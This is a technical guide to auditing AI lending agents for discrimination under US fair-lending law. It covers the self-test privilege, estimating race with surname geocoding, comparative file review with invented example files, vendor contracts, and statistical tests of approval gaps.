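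If the test shows that a violation more likely than not occurred, the lender must correct it to keep the privilege. That includes finding the policy or practice responsible, working out how far the problem extends and compensating any real applicant whom the test identifies as a victim.

The privilege does not cover comparative file review or statistical analysis of past decisions, because they use existing records. It also does not cover analysis that a lender performs while processing an application, which probably excludes most per-case monitoring. Controlled reruns are more likely to qualify. Having an agent decide on invented applicants closely resembles the fictitious-applicant test. Rerunning a real applicant's file under another name also produces a result that was not in the records, but the regulation does not address this case, and a court might decide that the privilege does not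 apply.

These rules give banks an incentive to test agents on invented applicants instead of real files. A test on invented applicants can show that an agent treats Black applicants worse without identifying any particular victim. The bank then has to fix the agent, but it can keep the privilege without searching old files for the people the agent refused. Rerunning real files might identify those people, and the bank would then owe them a remedy. These reruns do more good, and it would be a pity if lawyers steered banks away from them to avoid owing remedies.

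The privilege does not stop regulators from learning that a test took place, when, and by what method. The bank loses the privilege if it voluntarily gives any part of the results to an applicant, an agency or the public, uses them in its own defence, or can't produce the records of the test, which it must keep for 25 months. It can share the results with an independent auditor without losing the privilege. The privilege does not apply to a suit filed solely under state law, which matters more now that some states go further than federal law.

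### Finding out who belongs to which group

For loans to buy or refinance a main home, CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* requires lenders to ask for the applicant's ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age. Applicants can decline, in which case a lender that meets them in person notes their ethnicity, race and sex as far as it can from their appearance or surname. The rules treat an online application without video like one sent by post, and the lender need not follow up on missing answers. Agents that take applications by text chat may therefore leave more of these fields blank than loan officers did.

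For most other consumer credit, CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* forbids lenders from asking about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Lenders may ask for age, so an auditor can usually test for age discrimination with real dates of birth. A separate part of Regulation B covers collecting data on the owners of small businesses that apply for credit. The CFPB has postponed the start of collection more than once, so an auditor should check whether the lender has any of this data yet.

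One useful exception lets a lender ask for the forbidden information as part of a qualifying self-test. The lender must tell applicants that they needn't answer, that the purpose is to monitor compliance with ECOA, and that federal law forbids discrimination based on their answer or their refusal to give one. If it plans to fill gaps from appearance or surname, it must tell them that too. Self-reported data would be much better than estimates, though people who decline may differ from those who answer. The lender would also have to store the answers outside any file the agent can read.

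Group data is easier to get in onboarding in some ways. A passport shows nationality, sex and date of birth, and Regulation B's ban on asking applicants about characteristics such as race and sex doesn't apply to an account without credit. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin. The EU's AI Act permits providers of high-risk systems, under strict conditions, to use such data to detect bias, and UK law has a legal ground for using it in equality monitoring.

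### Estimating race from surname and neighbourhood

US auditors who lack recorded data on race usually estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers developed to study disparities in health care. BISG combines public census data on the racial make-up of people with each surname and on where people of each race live.

Call the applicant's race *r*, surname *s* and neighbourhood *g*. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each race for someone with that surname who lives there:

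$$P(r \mid s,g)=\frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r,s)}{\sum_{r'}P(r' \mid s)\,P(g \mid r',s)}$$

The last term on top is the share of people with that race and surname who live in the neighbourhood, and the census doesn't publish it. BISG assumes that among people of the same race, surname has no bearing on where they live. That replaces the missing term with one the census does provide:

$$P(r \mid s,g)\;\propto\;P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r)$$

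The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To get the probabilities, the auditor calculates the product on the right for each race and divides it by the sum of the products for all races. P(g | r) is the share of a race's national population that lives in the neighbourhood. People sometimes confuse it with the share of the neighbourhood's residents who belong to that race.

In a simplified example, a country has 200 million white adults, 30 million Black adults and nobody else. An applicant has a surname whose holders are 70% white and 30% Black, and lives in a neighbourhood of 400 white and 300 Black adults. That is 2 in every million of the country's white adults and 10 in every million of its Black adults. Multiplying each group's surname share by its neighbourhood rate gives 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 for white and 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 for Black, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 3.0 ÷ (1.4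 + 3.0), or about 68%.

The estimate is this high even though most people with the surname and most of the neighbours are white. Black people make up only 13% of the country's adults but a larger share of both groups, and the formula combines the two clues.

The real calculation uses six racial and ethnic categories. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes the version its staff used. They looked up each surname on a census list of 151,671 names and matched the address to a small census area, or to a postal code if the address was imprecise. They left out applicants they couldn't match. The list covers about 90% of the US population, so the CFPB expected to lose roughly a tenth of the records this way.

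The categories can also be too broad. The federal definitions behind the list count people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as white, so BISG can't show whether an onboarding agent asks customers with Arabic names for more documents than other white customers. To test this, an auditor would need nationality or place of birth from identity documents, or a separate list of names.

### How errors in the estimate distort a gap

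BISG is right more often than not, but its errors are systematic. *STRATA* (2025), which proposes an alternative method, reports a 15.1% error rate for BISG on Florida voter records. It also cites research finding that BISG often classifies members of racial minorities in affluent areas as white, and that such errors bias measured gaps in small-business loan approvals by up to 43%.

Suppose an agent refuses 20% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, a true gap of ten percentage points. Of the applicants whom the auditor labels Black using BISG, 80% are Black, and of those labelled white, 5% are Black. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the decisions, the labelled groups have refusal rates of 28% and 20.5%, so the measured gap is only 7.5 points. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) proves more generally that when estimated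 race replaces actual race in a regression, each group's result becomes a weighted mixture of the true results for several groups.

The same kind of error can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose 50 of 150 Black applicants live in affluent, mostly white areas, so the auditor labels them white. The agent refuses 20% of these 50, the same rate as for white applicants, and 35% of the other 100. The true refusal rate for Black applicants is still 30%, but the auditor sees 35% against 20%, a gap of 15 points instead of 10.

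Xin and colleagues review two mortgage studies in which BISG tended to overstate gaps and a study of loan approvals in which it understated them. In their own data, on North Carolina voters and car insurance premiums, BISG could err in either direction. An auditor therefore can't assume that the true gap is at least as large as the estimate.

Adding first names can reduce bias in the estimates. *$\ell$BISG* (2026) tests a newer variant of the method by estimating the share of each racial group in each county who were registered Democrats and comparing the estimates with the true shares. First names reduced the average bias for Black voters from 2.3 to 0.8 percentage points in Florida and from 2.6 to 1.4 in North Carolina, but increased it for some other groups. An error of one or two points matters a lot if the gap in refusal rates is only three points.

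An AI agent may read the same name and address that the auditor uses to estimate race. If the agent penalizes names common among Black Americans, it will treat Black applicants with those names worse than Black applicants without them. BISG also relies partly on surnames to tell the groups apart, so the estimated gap could be larger than the true one, though it could still be evidence of disparate treatment. One correction that Xin and colleagues describe makes the problem worse, because it assumes that surnames do not affect decisions once race, location and other recorded factors are taken into account. An auditor shouldn't rely on this correction unless the bank hides names from the agent.

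There is no official method for the next step. The CFPB's paper explains how to calculate the probabilities, but *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) points out that it doesn't explain how CFPB staff used them to estimate gaps. Some analysts assign a group to everyone whose probability is above a threshold, such as 80%, but the result can depend heavily on the threshold. Using the probabilities directly is usually better, so that the applicant above counts as 0.68 of a Black applicant and 0.32 of a white one. This can still leave some bias. In the CFPB's test on mortgage applicants, adding up the probabilities overestimated the number of Hispanic applicants by 4%, according to Rata Associates' *BISG Proxy Methodology* (2026).

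A lender that also makes mortgages can run the CFPB's kind of test itself by estimating the race of its mortgage applicants, calculating the gap in refusals, and comparing it with the gap based on the race they reported. The error may differ for credit cards, but the auditor will have some idea of its size and direction. Whatever the method, a probability of 68% is too low to establish one applicant's race in a comparison of individual files.

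### Choosing what to test first

No single audit can cover every product, group and decision point. Examiners favour areas where the risk of discrimination is high and the records are good enough to support a finding. Mortgages are a good place to start because lenders record applicants' race and the FHA still recognises disparate impact. But if a bank's agent only summarises mortgage files while deciding credit-card exceptions on its own, the auditor should probably start with credit cards, even though this means estimating applicants' race.

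Groups that make up a substantial part of the bank's market, or that recent audits skipped, deserve early attention. The agencies tell examiners not to look for racial discrimination in underwriting at a centre that refused fewer than five minority applicants, though they allow exceptions. If a lender approved almost all of 100 control-group applicants and refused all four from a protected group, examiners would still have strong reason to look. Small numbers are less of a problem with an agent, because the auditor can rerun it to generate more decisions.

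Examiners also prefer to analyse each underwriting centre separately if it can make decisions on its own. The closest equivalent for agents is a configuration, meaning a particular model with a particular prompt, policy and set of tools. The auditor can usually combine files from branches that use the same configuration, but needs to separate files from different configurations, even within one branch.

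The same goes for a model change partway through the period. Suppose the old model refused 20% of marginal applicants of either race and the new one refused 40%. Before the change, 300 white and 100 Black applicants had marginal files. The bank then expanded into a new city, and after the change 100 white and 300 Black applicants had marginal files. Across the whole year, the bank refused 25% of the white applicants and 35% of the Black applicants, although neither model treated the two groups differently. Pooling the files can also hide a real gap if the group that both models refuse more often applied mostly under the more lenient model.

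The simplest solution is to test only the period since the last change. If that leaves too few cases, the auditor can calculate the gap for each version and then average the gaps. If a bank edits its prompt every week, splitting the data at every edit would leave almost nothing to analyse. In that case, the auditor can run a fixed set of test files before and after each edit. If the agent's answers stay the same, apart from its normal variation, the auditor can reasonably treat the two versions as one.

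### What to require from a vendor

The company that supplies the agent or its model may hold much of the evidence, but a bank can't shift its responsibility to that company. The agencies warn that a lender may itself violate the law by taking part in a transaction when it knew, or reasonably should have known, that another party was discriminating. In June 2026, The Daily Record reported that regulators were questioning lenders about vendor risk and exit strategies. The April 2026 model-risk guidance covers validating vendors' products but not AI agents, so banks have to settle most of the details by contract.

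The contract should give the bank complete logs and the vendor's part of the prompt, in a form that auditors and examiners can use. It should require the vendor to give notice before changing the model and to update the version label with every change. Otherwise the model could change under the same name during the audit period, and auditors couldn't tell which version made which decisions. The bank also needs permission to run large numbers of test applications, which some vendors' terms or usage limits might block.

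Continued access to old model versions may be the hardest thing to obtain. Vendors regularly retire models, and nobody can then rerun their decisions. A bank could ask the vendor to keep each version available for at least 25 months after its last decision, and ideally for the five years in which applicants can sue. If the vendor won't agree, the bank can run an open-weight model, whose files it can download and store, though it may have to accept a less capable agent. If it can do neither, it should run its main tests before each version is retired and keep the results.

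## Comparing similar files

Once auditors have chosen a product and the groups to compare, they usually do a comparative file review. They compare refused applicants from the protected group with approved applicants from the control group, looking for people with similar qualifications who got different answers. Reading one file alone isn't enough, because the auditor needs to know whether the bank was as strict with everyone else.

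The OCC, FDIC, Federal Reserve Board, OTS and NCUA issued the current version of the method in 2009. The FDIC left it in place when it removed FDIC references to disparate impact from its examination manual in August 2025. Rata Associates' *Comparative File Review vs Matched-Pair Testing* (2026), from a company that sells fair-lending software, warns that vendors often call this method "matched-pair testing". The OCC uses that phrase for something else, namely sending testers who pose as potential applicants. (The company admits that its own website had mixed up the two.)

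The main example in this section is a bank whose AI agent decides on home-purchase loans. The auditor compares Black and white applicants, whose race the bank has recorded. Where a bank has no such record, examiners may infer the applicant's group from a surname or first name. They assume the lender drew the same conclusion from the name, unless the lender can show otherwise. The same assumption seems fair for an agent that reads names, but only when the name clearly indicates one group.

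### Finding marginal applicants

To identify marginal applicants, examiners first set aside refused applicants so weak that the bank would probably not have approved anyone like them, and approved applicants with no flaw serious enough to justify a refusal.

A refusal is most obviously marginal when the applicant narrowly missed the requirement the bank cited, but the FDIC's *Fair Lending — Appendix* lists many other signs. The bank may have interpreted facts harshly, such as the explanation for a gap in employment, when a more favorable reading was also reasonable. It may have failed to take reasonable steps to get information it needed. A refusal can be marginal even when the application looks hopeless. In the FDIC's example, an applicant's debt-to-income ratio is 50% against a limit of 36%, but it might fall to the limit if the bank counted some part-time earnings it had excluded.

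Another sign is a quick refusal for a reason that normally takes an underwriter longer to evaluate. An agent may spend the same two minutes on every file, so the number of steps in its log is probably a better guide than time. If the agent refused one applicant after three queries but made fifteen for others with the same problem, the auditor should look closely at that refusal.

Marginal approvals include approvals of applicants who only just met the standard or for whom the bank waived a requirement. They also include approvals of people who qualified because someone helped them or described them favourably, which are easy to miss when an agent prepares the file. If the agent has counted a second job, as in the example that opened this report, an exception can look like an ordinary approval. The auditor should therefore identify marginal files from the application as it was before the agent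 worked on it.

Examiners go back and forth between refusals and approvals when selecting marginal files, so that "marginal" means the same thing in both groups. If they find few marginal approvals, they read more approved files. If they still find few, this confirms that the bank rarely approves marginal applicants, so its marginal refusals are unlikely to involve disparate treatment.

### How many files to read

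The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures Appendix* (2009) sets the sample sizes for decisions to approve or refuse. Examiners normally count files from the previous twelve months.

| Files available | Read at least | Read at most |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusals, protected group** | | |
| 5–50 | All | 50 |
| 51–150 | 51 | 100 |
| More than 150 | 75 | 150 |
| **Approvals, control group** | | |
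| 20–50 | 20 | 5 times the refusals read, up to 50 |
| 51–250 | 51 | 5 times the refusals read, up to 125 |
| More than 250 | 100 | 5 times the refusals read, up to 300 |

If the bank refused 60 Black applicants and approved 400 white ones, examiners would read between 51 and 60 of the refusals and at least 100 of the approvals. They would read at most 255 approvals if they read 51 refusals, or 300 if they read all 60. They choose a number within each range based on the risk they found earlier and the strength of the bank's compliance programme.

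The minimum and maximum number of approvals to review sometimes conflict. With 12 refusals and 400 approvals, the minimum is 100 but the maximum is 60. OCC's *Fair Lending* (2023), the handbook for its examiners, tells them to review all the applicable files when this happens.

For interest rates and other loan terms, examiners compare approved borrowers in both groups and read fewer files, at most 75 from the protected group and 100 from the control group. The FDIC's current manual appears to contain a misprint in the top sample-size bracket for the protected group. The bracket starts above 150 approvals, but in the 2009 version and the OCC's handbook it starts above 100, so no bracket in the current manual covers a bank with 101 to 150 approvals.

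Examiners put every recorded exception to policy into the initial sample. They can also add incomplete applications if marginal files are scarce, or if far more people in one group withdrew or left their applications unfinished. When an applicant in the protected group never answered a question that would otherwise have led to a refusal, examiners can treat the file as a refusal for that reason. Under this rule, the sample could include some of the women from the earlier example who gave up after the agent asked for more documents.

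### Recording each file

Examiners enter each marginal applicant in a common spreadsheet. It always includes income, debts and loan amount, and the other columns depend on the lender's criteria. If credit scores regularly appear in the files, examiners record them even if the lender doesn't say it uses them. A comments column covers any help the applicant received, such as a waived requirement or a suggestion for paying off a debt, and any help the lender could have given but didn't.

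Before comparing files, OCC examiners interview underwriters to learn how the bank applies its criteria in practice. Everyone who will read files also meets to agree on details such as how to calculate debt ratios. For an agent, the people to interview are the staff who write its prompt and the underwriters who take its referrals.

Examiners need to adjust the figures if the lender used its discretion differently for different applicants. In the agencies' example, a lender approved a control-group applicant after counting short-term overtime, which lowered the applicant's debt ratio to 42%. It refused a protected-group applicant with a ratio of 46%, but had left out similar overtime that would have lowered the ratio to 41%. Examiners use 41% for the comparison, since 46% reflects the unequal treatment of overtime and would make the refused applicant look less qualified. For the same reason,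 auditors of agents should recalculate every ratio from the original documents, even when the agent's memo gives one.

### Finding overlaps

Examiners group the refused applicants by the reason the lender gave, then rank each group by how close the applicants came to qualifying. The applicant who came closest is the benchmark. Examiners compare each marginal approval from the control group with the benchmark on the factor behind the refusal. If every approved applicant was better qualified than the benchmark, the lender doesn't need to explain the outcomes, though it might still need to explain differences in the help it gave applicants. An approved applicant who was no better qualified is called an overlap, and examiners also compare that person with the other refused applicants.

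The eight invented files below come from the same three months and the same version of the agent. The bank's policy requires a credit score of at least 660, a debt-to-income ratio of at most 43%, and two recent paystubs. The agent may make exceptions to the debt-to-income limit for applicants with offsetting strengths, such as large savings. Reserves are the number of monthly loan payments that the applicant's savings would cover.

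| File | Group | Credit score | Debt-to-income ratio | Reserves (months) | Documents the agent requested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Black | 702 | 44.1% | 3 | None | Refused: debt ratio |
| B | Black | 688 | 45.0% | 4 | None | Refused: debt ratio |
| C | Black | 671 | 48.3% | 2 | None | Refused: debt ratio |
| D | Black | 694 | 41.2%, on stated income | 4 | None | Refused: income not verified |
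| E | White | 699 | 44.6% | 11 | Savings statement | Approved as an exception |
| F | White | 686 | 45.2% | 3 | None | Approved as an exception |
| G | White | 690 | 41.8% | 4 | Missing paystub | Approved |
| H | White | 742 | 43.4% | 9 | None | Approved as an exception |

The agent refused applicants A, B and C because of their debt ratios. A came closest to the limit, so A is the benchmark. The agent approved H, whose ratio was lower than A's, so that approval needs no explanation. It also approved E and F, whose ratios were higher than A's, so both are overlaps. F's ratio was also higher than B's, so F overlaps with B as well. Nobody with a ratio as high as C's got a loan, so nothing in these files suggests that the agent treated C unfairly.

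D is the benchmark for unverified income because no other applicant was refused for that reason. D and G had each sent one paystub instead of two. The agent asked G for the second paystub, received it and approved the loan, but it refused D without asking for one. G was no better qualified than D on any measure in the table, so G is also an overlap.

### Asking the lender to explain

An overlap is only an apparent violation, and the lender now has a chance to explain it. OCC examiners ask questions and request answers in writing. They record every answer, including those the bank later drops, because a changing story can damage the bank's credibility. They must not supply the explanation themselves. If they notice a weakness in a refused applicant's file, they can't conclude that it was the reason for the refusal unless the lender clearly relied on it at the time.

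The auditor should put these questions to the bank, not the agent. A loan officer may remember the decision, but an agent questioned a year later will normally just reread the file and write a plausible justification. The log from the day of the decision is better evidence, though not conclusive. The bank can use the log to work out its explanation, but it has to commit to a specific factor that the auditor can check against other files.

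If the bank says that the applicants were different, the difference has to be important enough to justify the treatment, and the bank must have applied it consistently. E had 11 months of reserves and A had three. The policy mentions savings, and the log shows that the agent cited them when it made an exception for E. But the agent asked E for a savings statement and never asked A, so the auditor also checks whether A had savings that the agent missed. A's application lists every account, and the total is three months. A search of the year's files also shows that the agent made exceptions for nearly all applicants of either race with at least nine months of reserves and ratios like theirs, so the explanation holds.

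The bank says it approved F because F had spent six years with the same employer, but A's file shows eight years with one employer. If a factor that supposedly helped a control-group applicant was also present for a similar applicant whom the lender refused, the appearance of disparate treatment remains. A also had a better score and ratio than F and equal reserves, so nothing in the files explains why F got the loan and A didn't.

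The bank might also say that G had verified income and D did not. That's true of the finished files, but only because the agent asked G for the paystub. A fair comparison uses the files as they stood before the request.

A lender may explain different outcomes by saying that the decision was a close call. The FDIC tells examiners to reject this explanation if the applicants were identical. They may accept it if the applicants had different strengths and weaknesses that different underwriters might reasonably weigh differently, provided that the lender didn't count those strengths selectively. The explanation is less persuasive for an agent, because the same agent decided both files. In any case, it fails for A and F because F had no compensating strength.

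A lender may also cite a "gut feeling" about an applicant. Examiners are sceptical of this because the feeling may come from a stereotype, and they ask what specific fact prompted it. Agents often write something similar in more professional language, such as "the overall profile presents elevated risk". The auditor should ask which facts led to that conclusion.

**"We made an exception."** Lenders may make exceptions, but they have to make them on the same basis for protected-group and control-group applicants. If a bank says it helped someone because they were a long-standing customer, examiners ask for evidence that such relationships also helped protected-group applicants, or that lacking one counted against control-group applicants. Some reasons are too unusual to check this way. A bank might approve a weak application because an important client referred the applicant, and this can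 be lawful even if the bank refuses a similar protected-group applicant who had no such connection. Examiners are sceptical if an ordinary prudent lender wouldn't have valued the connection. If the connection appears nowhere in an agent's inputs, the agent can hardly have acted on it, so the auditor should ask whether an employee stepped in.

A lender that blames a specific mistake has to show that the mistake happened. Suppose the lender says the agent couldn't ask applicant D for the paystub because its messaging tool had failed. If the log shows that the agent sent requests to two other applicants within the same hour, the explanation fails. If the tool really was down, the auditor would check whether the agent also refused white applicants with missing paystubs during the failure.

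A lender that blames a mistake about the rules needs similar evidence that the mistake affected both groups. The interagency version lets examiners excuse a reasonable misunderstanding without such evidence, but the OCC handbook does not include that exception.

If the lender can't say what the mistake was, it has to show that discrimination is the less likely explanation. The OCC gives weight to a bank's record of lending frequently to the protected group and training its staff seriously. Staff training is weak evidence about an agent, because it doesn't change how the model reads a file. The agent's record of decisions on similar applicants is far more relevant.

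The agencies accept inconsistent decision-making as a defence only if the lender gives examples showing that similar protected-group applicants received the favourable treatment about as often, and to about the same degree, as control-group applicants. Banks will probably use this defence often, because a language model can give different answers to the same file. Evidence that the agent's answers vary isn't enough, because an agent can be both inconsistent and biased. If the lender does provide the required examples, examiners find no violation, though the OCC would still warn the bank that inconsistent decisions create a risk of future discrimination.

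A lender that says it didn't know the applicant's race must show that the people who decided could not have known. Examiners assume that they did know if the lender keeps records of race for that product, if anyone met the applicant in person, or if the applicant's name would have made it obvious. A bank can establish this more precisely for an agent than for an employee, because it can produce the agent's exact input. It would have to check all of that input, including letters and bank statements, because a name removed from the application form may still appear in the attachments.

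If the bank can't adequately explain its treatment of F or G, the examiner has found apparent violations against A, B and D. The OCC treats any clear instance of potential disparate treatment as a potential violation, even if it comes from comparing only two files. Examiners then expand the sample to find out whether there is a pattern.

### Searching every file

The sample sizes are limited because people read slowly. An agent's records are mostly electronic, so an auditor can compare all of them. For example, 300 refused Black applicants and 4,000 approved white applicants form 1.2 million possible pairs, which a computer can easily compare.

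A simple search keeps a pair if both applicants wanted the same product, dealt with the same version of the agent and had the same problem, and if the approved applicant was no better on score, debt ratio or reserves. In the eight files, this finds F with A, F with B, and G with D. It leaves out E, whose reserves were larger. People still have to read the pairs, because the search covers only the facts in its columns.

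That rule is strict enough to drop a pair because the approved applicant's score was one point higher. The auditor can allow small differences, such as ten points of credit score or one month of reserves, but should set these limits before running the search. Otherwise an auditor could loosen them to produce a finding, or a bank could tighten them to remove one.

A search this large will probably find some refused Black applicants who were at least as well qualified as approved white applicants even if the agent is fair, since its answers on borderline files vary. The auditor should therefore also search for the reverse, refused white applicants who were at least as well qualified as approved Black applicants. The two counts aren't directly comparable if the groups differ in size. If the bank approved 4,000 white applicants and 400 Black applicants, each refused Black applicant is compared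 with ten times as many approved files as each refused white applicant. Using a random sample of 400 white approvals makes the comparison fairer, but the groups' qualifications may still differ, so the counts are only a rough guide. The statistical tests in the next section measure the size of a gap better.

The auditor should compare the agent's steps as well as its final decisions. In the paystub case, the auditor would take every file that arrived without a paystub, whatever happened later, and check which applicants the agent asked for one. The same approach works for the other decision points listed earlier, even when all the applicants being compared got their loans.

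Lenders can run a similar check before sending a refusal. The agencies permit "second review" programmes, in which a lender compares a proposed refusal of a protected-group applicant with approvals of similar control-group applicants. Lenders may use these programmes only to make sure that they apply their standards evenly. Applying easier standards to one group would itself be evidence of disparate treatment.

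A bank that does its own file comparison well may face a shorter examination. Examiners can rely on the bank's work if it covers the same product, group and stage of lending as their examination, and decisions from the past two years. They check the bank's data by rereading 10% of the files from each group, up to 50. They also ask whether the bank recorded the help that applicants received, so they may not rely fully on a review that covers only the AI agent's final decisions.

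### Where file comparison fails

Some banks fall below the minimums in the size table or have too few marginal files, and searching every file won't help if too few people applied. A shortage of marginal files can also be misleading. If an agent counts extra income for most marginal white applicants, few of their files will look marginal afterwards. An auditor who relied on the agent's figures might conclude that the bank rarely approves marginal applicants, and so that its refusals of Black applicants were fair.

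In other cases there are plenty of files but no close match. One applicant has a better score and another more savings, and the policy doesn't rank them. Business loans are especially hard to compare, since a bakery and a trucking company may have little in common. For these loans, the agencies tell examiners to take up to ten refusals from the past three months and ten approvals for similar businesses and purposes, compare each file first with the lender's standards, and then check whether departures from those standards worked against a protected group. The same approach can help with unusual consumer loans, but it's weaker when the standards are vague.

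Free text is a larger problem with agents than with credit scores. Two applicants with the same figures may each send a letter explaining a missed payment, and the agent may accept only one explanation. The auditor can have two people separately record the main facts in each letter, such as the cause and whether the applicant attached proof, and then match files on those facts. But the agent may have responded to something the readers didn't record. For example, if it favors letters in fluent English, it could disadvantage applicants by national origin while appearing to judge only how convincing their letters were. The auditor can test this by rerunning the file with a different letter.

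Finally, people who already know the outcome tend to find reasons for it. Someone who reads that the bank refused A will notice the small savings, and someone who reads that it approved F will notice the steady job. The standard method doesn't protect against this, because examiners draw their samples by outcome and know the outcomes when they choose the marginal files. An auditor can do better by giving reviewers the files without the decision, the applicant's name and group, or the agent's memo, which will usually present the facts to support the agent's decision. Someone else reveals the decision only after the reviewers have ranked the applicants on each factor.

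## Statistical tests on the agent's actual decisions

Searching for matched files can identify applicants whom an agent may have treated unfairly, but it's a poor way to measure how large a gap is or how easily chance could have produced it. Auditors measure these by analysing all the decisions together. OCC examiners consider using a statistical model instead of a manual file review when a product has many applications, or when a complicated price list makes similar files hard to find by hand. *Anatomy of a Fair-Lending Exam* (Calem and Longhofer, 2000) uses a real examination of a large mortgage lender to show what statistics can and can't contribute.

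### Measuring a gap

Suppose an agent decided 2,400 mortgage applications in a year. It approved 1,600 of 2,000 white applicants (80%) and 288 of 400 Black applicants (72%). The simplest measure is the difference between the control group's approval rate, $p_c$, and the protected group's, $p_p$:

$$D = p_c - p_p = 0.80 - 0.72 = 0.08$$

The standard error shows how much this difference would typically vary by chance, given the number of applicants in each group ($n_c$ and $n_p$):

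$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{n_c}+\frac{p_p(1-p_p)}{n_p}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.16}{2000}+\frac{0.2016}{400}} \approx 0.024$$

The gap is about 3.3 standard errors, which exceeds the conventional threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors, in either direction, in 5% of audits, and a gap of at least 3.3 in only about 1 in 1,000. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 3 to 13 points.

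Many analysts prefer the adverse impact ratio, which divides one approval rate by the other:

$$AIR = \frac{p_p}{p_c} = \frac{0.72}{0.80} = 0.90$$

Under the "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.80 suggests a disparity large enough to matter. This agent's ratio is 0.90, so it passes, even though the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The rule comes from federal hiring guidelines that may be withdrawn. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment law. The agency responsible for them has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Either way, lenders shouldn't treat 0.80 as a pass mark.

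The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. The same agent refused 28% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants, so Black applicants were 1.4 times as likely to be turned down. If an agent approved 95% of one group and 80% of the other, the ratio would be 0.84, which passes, although the second group's refusal rate would be four times as high. If an agent granted exceptions to 10% of white applicants and 7% of Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.70, which fails, although the gap would be three points. It's better to report both groups' rates so readers can see the size of the gap. If the auditor has only estimated race, the ratio can come out too close to 1, as it did with the simpler estimators in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*.

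Interest rates and fees need a different measure. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) notes that the standardized mean difference has a precedent in credit. It divides the difference between the two groups' average prices by the standard deviation, *s*, a measure of how widely prices vary among borrowers:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_p - \bar{x}_c}{s}$$

If Black borrowers pay 7.10% on average, white borrowers pay 6.95% and the standard deviation is 0.50 points, then *d* is 0.30. However, an agent can lower *d* by pricing erratically. If its prices varied twice as much, *d* would fall to 0.15, but Black borrowers would still pay 0.15 points more, or about $300 in the first year of a $200,000 loan. The auditor should therefore also report the gap in dollars.

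### How many applicants a test needs

An audit that finds no significant gap may simply have had too few applicants. Suppose the true approval rates are 80% and 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the 5% significance level, the auditor needs this many applicants in each group:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_c(1-p_c)+p_p(1-p_p)\,]}{(p_c-p_p)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.3371}{0.0009} \approx 2{,}900$$

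The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power.

The bank in the example had only 400 Black applicants. With 2,000 white applicants for comparison, its audit would detect a true three-point gap only about a quarter of the time. The smallest gap it could detect with 80% power is about 6.7 points, and even an unlimited number of white applicants would lower that only to just over six. If such an audit finds a gap of two points, the auditor shouldn't report that the agent is fair, because the data would fit anything from a gap of about two points in Black applicants' favour to one of about six points against them.

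Testing only marginal applicants can greatly reduce the number of applications needed to detect a disparity. Suppose a fifth of each group is marginal, and the agent approves 50% of marginal white applicants but 35% of marginal Black applicants. It approves all other applicants at the same rate in both groups, and the overall approval rates are 80% and 77%. Detecting the 15-point gap takes about 170 marginal applicants per group, which a bank would have after roughly 830 applications per group. Detecting the 3-point overall gap would take 2,900 per group. As in a file review, the auditor has to identify the marginal files based on the applications as they arrived.

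A very large lender has the opposite problem, because even minor gaps become statistically significant when samples run into the thousands (*Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly*, 2023). With 100,000 applicants in each group, a gap of half a percentage point would be significant. That gap is small as a rate but amounts to 500 more refusals, so someone still has to decide whether it matters.

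### Adjusting for credit differences

The 8-point gap might reflect differences in applicants' finances. To check this, auditors usually fit a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor relates to the chance of approval while holding the others constant:

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \alpha + \beta G_i + \gamma_1 x_{1i} + \dots + \gamma_k x_{ki}$$

Here $p_i$ is applicant *i*'s chance of approval, and $G_i$ is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a white one. The *x* terms are credit factors such as credit score and debt ratio. The fraction on the left is the odds of approval, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. The auditor is mainly interested in β, because $e^{\beta}$ is the ratio of a Black applicant's odds to those of a white applicant with the same credit factors.

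With no controls, the odds of approval are 4 for white applicants (an 80% chance) and 2.57 for Black applicants (72%), an odds ratio of 0.64. Suppose that adding credit score, debt ratio and savings raises the ratio to 0.80. If a white applicant has an 80% chance of approval, a Black applicant with the same finances has odds of 3.2, or a chance of about 76%. The controls explain about half of the gap. With only 400 Black applicants, the remaining four points would probably not be statistically significant, but it would be wrong to conclude that credit differences explain the whole gap.

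Results in percentage points are easier to understand than odds ratios. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* reports that federal agencies prefer this kind of evidence, which controls for creditworthiness, to a simple comparison of rates.

It helps to add the controls in steps and report each result. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024) starts with no controls, then adds credit score, debt ratio and loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan relative to the home's value). It next sorts these factors into narrow bands, then allows for every combination of bands, and finally accounts for differences between lenders. Bands are useful because lenders have cutoffs. If the limit is 43%, a rise in debt ratio from 42% to 44% may matter far more than a rise from 30% to 32%, and a straight-line model would miss that.

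An auditor can also let the gap between groups vary with credit score, since bias may appear only among marginal applicants. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) did this for a language model's decisions on test mortgage applications, controlling for income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and location. It found no significant difference in decisions between applications with typically white names and those with typically Black names.

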